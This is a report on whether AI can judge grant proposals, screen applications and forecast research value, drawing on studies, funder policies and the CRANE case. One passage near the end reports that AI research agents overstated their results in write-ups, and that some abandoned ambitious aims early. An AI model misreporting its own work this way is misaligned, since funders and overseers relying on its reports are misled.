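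## Can AI systems judge research proposals?

Lotteries and distributed review spare experts some work, and AI systems might spare them more. A funder could use AI to match proposals with reviewers, screen out weak proposals, score the rest, or check reviewers' scores for bias.

Matching proposals to reviewers is the least controversial use of AI. China's National Natural Science Foundation, which receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year, uses software to find suitable reviewers and avoid conflicts of interest. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that funders in Canada, Norway and Russia do the same. Mistakes do limited harm because a badly matched reviewer can decline. Finding close experts is valuable because only their scores predicted results in the Novo Nordisk data. Reviewers are also scarce.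 *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that academics decline nine out of ten of UKRI's review requests.

### How closely do AI scores match reviewers' scores?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It used 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested six, giving each only the sections on the project's vision and approach.

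The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave most proposals between 4 and 5.5 on a six-point scale, so its scores were of little use as absolute grades. Thelwall and colleagues therefore averaged its scores over ten differently worded prompts and compared the resulting ranking with the human rankings.

| Average rank correlation | With individual reviewers | With individual panel members |
|---|---|---|
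| Best AI model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model did almost as well as a reviewer but much worse than a panel member. The second comparison is unfair, though, because panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make them agree with one another even if they read nothing else.

If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.24 and their errors are independent, each reviewer's scores have a correlation of about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with the average score of a very large group of reviewers. The model's correlation with that average is a little under 0.4 (0.19/0.49). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one reviewer in the first round. On these figures, the correlation with the large group's average is 0.70 for the average of three reviewers, 0.67 for two reviewers and the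 model, and 0.62 for two reviewers alone. The 0.67 figure assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' and that the funder gives its score less weight than theirs.

A model's reviews may raise different points even when its scores are similar. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws such as inflated budgets and unrealistic timetables in six computer science proposals. The AI reviewers mostly missed flaws that made a proposal unclear. Their comments were largely valid, but leaned towards checking compliance instead of judging the proposal as a whole. Having five AI "personas" review each proposal and rank one another's comments worked no better than asking a single model once.

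### Agreement is not accuracy

These correlations measure how closely a model's scores match those of reviewers, which only weakly predict what a project will produce. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would predict no better than they do. Where the scores differ, the model might be wrong, or its score might reflect something the reviewers missed.

All six models were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But even a model that perfectly reproduced the large group's verdict would correlate with individual reviewers at only 0.49. If a model became a better judge than the reviewers, its correlation with them might fall.

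A better test is to compare AI scores with what the projects produced. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, tried this with proposals to use three instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's neutron source. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals in a round, then calculated a strength s for each proposal so that the chance of proposal i beating proposal j was sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Ranking 50 proposals this way takes 1,225 comparisons and costs less than $6. They estimated that three human reviews of each proposal would cost about $8,200.

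The correlation between the AI and human rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds. Ding and colleagues conclude that the AI was no worse than people at identifying proposals that led to publications. But on their measure, a ranking that put every productive proposal at the top would score close to 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. The AI scored 0.48 on one instrument and 0.54 on another, and the reviewers scored 0.47 and 0.51. So the AI matched the reviewers mainly because neither predicted publications much better than chance. The test also covered only accepted proposals, which makes prediction harder.

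### Screening out weak proposals

Screening is easier, because reviewers agree more about bad proposals than about good ones. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI to screen applications for biomedical grants. It trained three small language models on the text and review scores of past proposals. If all three put a new proposal in the bottom group, two experienced reviewers briefly check it, and either of them can send it on to full review.

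The foundation first ran the system in 2022, in secret, alongside its ordinary review. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals for rejection and the reviewers reinstated 30, so the system would have rejected 86. One of those 86 won a grant through the ordinary process. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about five winners.

In 2023 the foundation started using the system for real decisions. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals for rejection, and the reviewers confirmed 63. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a later round in which the models flagged 122 of 714, and the reviewers confirmed 76. A full review involves three detailed reports, so the later round saved 228 reports but required 244 quick readings. Some reviewers doubted that this was worth the effort.

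Whether screening is worthwhile depends on the cost of wrongly rejecting a proposal. The money goes to another project, so the loss is the difference in value between the two. Suppose a full review costs £1,000 and a wrongly rejected proposal would have produced £100,000 more benefit than its replacement. Screening then pays only if fewer than one in 100 of the rejected proposals would have won funding. In the foundation's trial, one in 86 would have, so screening would not have paid on these assumptions. With heavy-tailed returns, the average loss could be much larger than £100,000.

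The foundation can no longer count its mistakes, because it doesn't fully review the proposals it screens out. It could learn more by sending a random sample of those proposals to reviewers who don't know that the models flagged them.

Other screening systems have done much worse. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested two methods on 959 proposals to an Indian government programme, of which a committee had passed 323. A language model rejected 175 of those 323, while a simple keyword search rejected 68. The committee had also rejected 39% of the proposals that the language model let through, against 31% for the keyword search, so being stricter overall doesn't explain the model's poor result. However, the keyword search used lists written for this programme. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name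 the language model, and they added rules that made it reject proposals containing certain phrases. A better model with better instructions might do much better.

### The CRANE case

In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a British cybersecurity network called CRANE had used AI to reject half the applications to a funding call before anybody read them. Oxford University leads the network, which has £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

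The call was apparently CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, which offered about £580,000 in total, with grants of up to £50,000 each. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI might reasonably decide alone on small grants, where expert review can cost too much relative to the award.

But rejecting half the applications is much riskier than rejecting the weakest few. If a screening tool were as accurate as Gemma 3 27B was in the UKRI study, and scores followed bell curves, rejecting the fifth of applications it scored lowest would lose about 5% of those that a large group of reviewers would put in the top tenth. Rejecting the half it scored lowest would lose about 24% of them. A lottery that rejected half the applications would lose 50% of them on average, so even this tool would do better, at least by the reviewers' standards.

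### What funders allow

Most funders' rules are stricter for reviewers than for the funders themselves. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026) bans reviewers from delegating any part of their judgment. They may not ask AI to summarise a proposal, draft a review or check whether a review has missed something important, even if the model runs on their own computer. They may use it to polish their language or look up information on the topic, as long as they keep the proposal confidential.

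UKRI had a similar policy in July 2026. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers use generative AI only to refine their language and tells them not to speculate about whether an applicant used it. UKRI and six other British organisations say in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. They may still use secure AI tools to "process" applications, a word that could cover anything from sorting them by topic to recommending rejections.

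In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment, as part of a plan to at least halve processing times by 2031. They include more distributed peer review, limits on the number of applications to some calls, and a test of letting UKRI staff reject weak applications without outside review. UKRI will also run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. This trial can't harm applicants, but on its own it would again measure only whether AI agrees with people. UKRI could learn more by also comparing the AI's conclusions with what the funded projects achieved.

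In the United States, the NIH had banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews by 2024, according to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. In July 2025 the agency added that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work. The NSF holds applicants responsible for the accuracy and originality of their proposals and encourages them to disclose any use of AI.

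### When AI writes the proposals

Funders are considering AI partly because applicants already use it. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose 17% from 2022 to 2024, and 57% from 2022 to 2025. The increase from 2022 to 2025 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

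Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think AI played a significant part, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT launched. But Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that money is also tighter, so researchers may be applying more often because they have fewer alternatives.

AI can also make proposals less informative. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a strong proposal is a sign of a good idea, but that no longer holds if AI makes it easy to write a convincing proposal about a weak idea. Rees and Wilsdon call this "quality compression", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

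Review would become much less reliable if AI made proposals look even moderately more alike in quality. If AI halved the differences in apparent quality, and reviewers made the same errors as before, the reliability of three NIH reviewers' average score would fall from 0.61 to 0.28. The funder would need 12 reviewers per proposal to get back to 0.61, and it would also have more proposals to review.

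AI-assisted proposals also seem to be less original. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated applicants' use of AI from telltale words in the abstracts of American proposals and grants. When the same scientist used more AI, the proposal was closer to work that the agency had recently funded. Among funded projects, going from low to high AI use lowered a project's rank for distinctiveness by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Having AI rewrite old abstracts barely changed the abstracts' distinctiveness, which suggests that the ideas had become more similar as well as the wording.

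At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding, though there was no clear difference at the NSF. These are correlations, and scientists may use more AI when proposing conventional work. If AI does cause the shift, a funder of speculative research will receive more applications but fewer speculative ones.

If proposals become less informative, funders may rely more on applicants' track records, as Rees and Wilsdon recommend, though they acknowledge that this could favour people who have already succeeded. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, add that preliminary data and established partnerships are often the products of earlier grants. They cite a Dutch study in which early-career scientists who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost.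 Speculative fields would suffer most, since few people have a record in them. Trattner and LaRosa therefore propose small grants to develop questions that aren't yet ready for a full application. UKRI plans to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, which may be fairer to newcomers but takes more time.

### Conservatism and bias

A model trained on past scores learns what reviewers used to like. The "la Caixa" Foundation warned its reviewers that the models might flag a good proposal for being unusual. The winning proposal that the system would have rejected was very different from the projects the foundation normally funds. The two people who checked it also missed its value, perhaps because they knew the models had flagged it.

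General-purpose models haven't been trained on a funder's past decisions, but they may still judge a proposal by how familiar it looks. Sandström and Thelwall had several models score 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated more strongly with the experts' scores when it was given only the title and summary (0.33) than when it was given the full text (0.24). The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but the model's scores may have depended more on the topic than on the details of the research.

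Because models tend to copy people, they could help find bias in human scores. A funder could train a model on its reviewers' past scores, then give it two versions of a proposal that differ only in, say, how fluent the English is. If the model scores the fluent version higher, the reviewers may have favored fluent English too. A funder could also ask for another review whenever a model's score differs greatly from the reviewers' scores. This is one of the safest uses of AI scores, because a mistake leads only to an extra review, but this check won't catch a bias that the model and the reviewers share.

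### Gaming and shared errors

Applicants can learn to write for the model. If a funder uses an open-weight model to keep proposals confidential, applicants can download the same model and test their drafts on it. Suppose an applicant writes 20 equally good versions of a proposal, and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the applicant causes it deliberately. The "la Caixa" Foundation accepts that somebody could get a nonsensical proposal past its models, but its reviewers would then reject it, a protection that a funder lacks if it lets AI choose the winners.

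Using one model for every proposal also exposes them all to the same errors. Suppose 50 proposals use an unfamiliar method, and 30% of reviewers would reject any proposal that uses it. If each goes to a different reviewer, about 35 pass. If a single model judges them all and has a 30% chance of rejecting the method, the average number that pass is still 35, but there is a 30% chance that none do. If the aim is to find out whether the method works, and a few projects would be enough, using different reviewers is much safer.

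Averaging the scores of several models may not help much. In the Swedish study, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts' scores, so the models probably shared some errors. A rejected applicant can normally try another funder, but this helps less if that funder uses a similar model.

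## Can automated forecasts guide money between fields?

Scoring proposals perfectly within each field would not be enough to guide money between fields. Dividing money between fields requires predicting how much value extra funding would add in each one, not the field's total results. Suppose a tool correctly forecasts that battery research will produce 100 major results in the next ten years and soil science will produce 20, all equally valuable. If another £10 million would produce one more result in battery research but four more in soil science, soil science should get the money.

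No existing tool makes this kind of forecast, but several predict something related.

| Tool | What it predicts | What the funder would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Citation and concept networks | Which papers or topics will attract attention | How much of that depends on the funder's money, and what it is worth |
| Models of research results | Which method will work better, or what an experiment will find | Whether success would be worth more than success in another field |
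| General forecasters | Whether a defined event will happen by a certain date | A set of events that captures a field's value |

### Which topics will grow?

In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described DELPHI in *Nature Biotechnology*, a system trained on papers from 42 biotechnology journals to predict which new papers would become the most central 5% in the citation network. They proposed using it to build funding portfolios. In a test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies. But like the stories about CRISPR, the test began with known successes, so it doesn't show how many of the papers DELPHI picked turned out to be unimportant.

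DELPHI works only on published papers. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) tried to predict the impact of ideas that nobody had published yet. Gu and Krenn built a network of scientific concepts from more than 21 million papers, added citation data, and used a machine-learning model to predict which new combinations of concepts would become highly cited. In most experiments, given one combination that later had a high impact and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time.

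Automated forecasts are less useful than they sound when successes are rare. Suppose one combination in 1,000 has a high impact, and a model's scores follow bell curves. If a funder picks the top-scoring 1% of combinations, it will catch about 30% of the successes, but only about 3% of its picks will succeed, which is still 30 times the success rate of choosing at random.

*Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne, 2021) presents similar forecasts for computer science, developed partly to inform funding decisions. Topics are closer to fields than single papers are, but a topic's growth is a poor guide to how much good extra money would do there. If returns are logarithmic and other funders double the total spending on a topic, the next pound spent there will do half as much good, unless the topic has also become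 more promising. A correct forecast of rapid growth can therefore be a reason to spend less on a topic.

### Which ideas will work?

Language models can predict results more directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict, from descriptions of two AI research ideas, which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A version of GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance.

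On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64% right and a majority vote of five experts got 49%, a difference of only seven pairs. If Wen and colleagues had known in advance which expert was best on each topic and used only that expert's answers, the human score would have been 60%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on a similar task, which also picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But the ideas in their main test came from the same years as the training data, so that test did not strictly measure forecasting.

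Predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences is harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on questions about 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14–26% correctly, and experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however predictable they rated the result. A funder choosing between experiments needs to know which predictions are reliable, because there is little point in paying for an experiment whose result is already clear.

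*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Compared with simply repeating the last score, recent models closed half the gap between that method's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. The best models in the study date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

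All of these predictions could help a funder choose between rival approaches to one problem, or decide which to try first. But they don't compare the value of a better chatbot defence with that of a better battery.

### How good are AI forecasters in general?

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on general questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI system.

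ForecastBench, another regular comparison, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their current performance.

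AI systems have also done well in open contests. On 20 August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported in October that they finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

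Most of the questions in these competitions have clear answers within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Some come from prediction markets, so a forecaster can do well by staying close to the market price. A funder comparing fields has no such price and may wait decades for an answer. The funder could still ask narrower questions, such as whether any team will store energy below a certain cost by 2030, and request the probability of each event with and without a new programme. Someone would then have to decide how much each event is worth.

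### How a good forecast can misdirect money

Most of these tools predict things that are easy to count. A funder that uses predicted citations to divide its budget will favour fields that cite a lot. Benchmark scores avoid that problem, but many fields have no benchmarks, and scores from different fields are measured in different units.

The tools also learn mostly from research that somebody funded and published. The model trained by Wen and colleagues got 77% right on ideas from published papers, but 64% on 35 ideas from other researchers' unpublished projects, which included both ideas that worked and ideas that didn't. The unpublished set is small, but it is closer to what a funder has to judge.

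According to The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi's leadership in AI for Metascience*, a British project's framework, TRACK, follows "phoenixes", ideas that missed out on funding but later thrived elsewhere. This could show which ideas a funder was wrong to reject, but not what would have happened to ideas that nobody funded.

Ordinary accuracy scores also hardly test whether a forecaster can judge small probabilities, which is a problem when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of speculative fields will turn out to be enormously valuable. One forecaster gives every field a 1% chance, and another gives every field 0.1%. The second undervalues the fields tenfold, but its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.00008. A system could therefore match the best human forecasters on most questions and still be badly wrong about the few fields that matter most.

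Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a tool forecasts that a topic will grow by 20% and a funder gives it more money in response, the topic may grow by 25%. That growth makes the tool look reliable, even if the extra money achieved little of value. If a low forecast leads funders to abandon a field, the field's lack of results will seem to confirm the forecast. The effect is stronger when many funders use the same tool.

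### PrimeScientist

A system can decide what to try next as results come in, instead of forecasting each option's value. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that divides an AI agent's effort between research plans. One AI writes and revises the plans, and another carries them out and gets a score between 0 and 1. Both use up the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The plans form a tree, in which each new plan is a variation on an earlier one.

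To choose between branches that it has already tested, PrimeScientist gives each a probability proportional to

Q^α, where α = min(1/r, 10).

Q is the branch's average score so far, and r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose one branch has a Q of 0.8 and another has a Q of 0.4.

| Budget left | α | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
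| 20% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 99.9% |

The system explores widely at first and concentrates on the leading branch as the money runs out. For a branch it hasn't tried, it replaces Q with the parent branch's score multiplied by the square root of the planner's estimate of how promising the new plan is.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others, keeping the rest of the system the same. UCT is a standard formula that gives a bonus to branches the system has rarely tried.

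| Rule | Average score with GPT-5, 8 tasks | Average score with GPT-5-mini, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeScientist | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| UCT | 0.551 | not tested |
| Greedy (always or nearly always the best branch) | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| Fixed α of 3 | not tested | 0.452 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.546 | 0.502 |

PrimeScientist had the best average in both comparisons, but random choice did better on some tasks. With GPT-5, random choice scored 0.750 against PrimeScientist's 0.698 on a task about inducing false statements in language models, and was barely ahead on a task about speeding up image blurring. With GPT-5-mini, random choice scored 0.664 against 0.555 on QuestBench, which tests whether models ask the right questions.

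Some of these differences are probably noise. Random choice was the worst rule on QuestBench with GPT-5 but the best with GPT-5-mini. A fixed α of 3 also did worse on average than either extreme (random choice or an α of 10), which is hard to explain except by chance. The GPT-5 results come from one search per rule and task, and the others from two or three.

PrimeScientist also beat AutoResearch, a simpler system that keeps improving a single line of work. Across 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist's average score was 10% higher with half as many attempts, though two-thirds of the total gain came from one task. Both systems had the same token budget, so PrimeScientist saved on experiments but not on AI costs.

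A funder could borrow the idea of exploring more while there is still time to use what it learns. But most public funders get new money every few years. If UKRI followed this rule within each four-year budget, it would become cautious in the final year for no good scientific reason.

The rule may also penalize long shots too heavily. PrimeScientist is meant to find the single best result, but it rates each branch by its average score. A branch with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore rates no higher than one with two scores of 0.5, even though it has produced a much better result. The system also drops any plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent branch's average. It can work only because every attempt gets a score on a common scale within hours, and no funder has such scores for comparing fields.

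### What if pilot studies were nearly free?

AI agents could help more by running pilot studies than by forecasting their results. Suppose each speculative field has a 2% chance of being worth £100 million after all later costs, and a pilot study would show whether it is. The pilot's expected value is £2 million, so it isn't worth running if it costs £3 million. If agents could run it for £100,000, it would be worth 20 times its cost. A budget of £30 million would then pay for 300 pilots instead of ten, raising the chance of finding at least one valuable field from 18% to 99.8%.

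A thirtyfold cost saving is realistic for some work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, and another AI wrote the code for both groups. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

However, these problems came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They found no truly new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions or in the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have called for any.

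Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent, with six days and $3,000 of AI credits per question. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. These authors knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made their judgments harsher.

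The two agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' own, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credits unspent. A funder who relied on a pilot study like this could drop a good field because its ideas were poorly tested.

Agents can also report success too readily. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published, which the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

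Unreliable pilots can still be useful if they are cheap enough. Suppose 2% of 300 fields are valuable, and an agent runs a £100,000 pilot on each field that detects only a fifth of the valuable ones and wrongly approves 5% of the others. The agent would approve about 16 fields, of which only about one would be valuable. If people then checked every approved field with a £3 million study, the funder would spend about £65 million for each valuable field it found, compared with £150 million if it skipped the pilots and studied every field. But rejection by a pilot should lower a field's estimated chance of being valuable only from 2% to 1.7%, so it would be a mistake to write off the rejected fields.

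These agents may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 was almost three times as efficient in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Agents may take longer to improve at choosing what to investigate. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low for novelty and generality. A sentence or two setting the research area also changed the kind of research the agents did, so a funder comparing fields could get different answers by describing the fields differently.

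All of this evidence comes from research that agents can do on a computer. An agent could not have discovered how deep the clear Antarctic ice was, for example, unless somebody drilled into it. If pilots become cheap only in computational fields, those fields will produce more promising early results, and a funder who simply counts such results will give them too much money.

### A test a funder could run

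Testing these forecasts on past research is difficult because a language model's training data includes later discoveries. A model told to forecast as if it were 1995, for example, has been trained on text about CRISPR. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using ideas published after their model's training data ended, but that leaves only a year or two of results. A funder who wants to know whether a tool can predict long-term value has to record its forecasts now and check them years later.

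The funder could begin by listing 200 narrow topics that might receive an extra grant. For each topic, AI systems and human experts would forecast the results after three, seven and 15 years, with and without the grant. The funder should compare these forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that recent growth will continue, because a complicated tool is not worth using if it is no more accurate than the rule. It should define the results in advance and include measures other than citations, such as patents and the judgement of a panel that doesn't know which topics got the money.

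The funder would then seal the forecasts so they can't influence anyone, and give the extra grants to 100 topics drawn at random. If a tool is useful, grants should make a bigger difference to topics where it predicted a large gain than where it predicted a small one. A tool that only predicts which topics will grow anyway would fail this test.

This test would need more topics than one that only measured what extra money achieves on average. With 200 topics split evenly into high and low predicted gains, the funder could reliably detect a difference in what extra money achieves between the two halves only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 topics, it could detect a difference of about 0.35. Several funders could pool their topics to reach 1,000, and they could at least see from the three-year results which tools were already failing.
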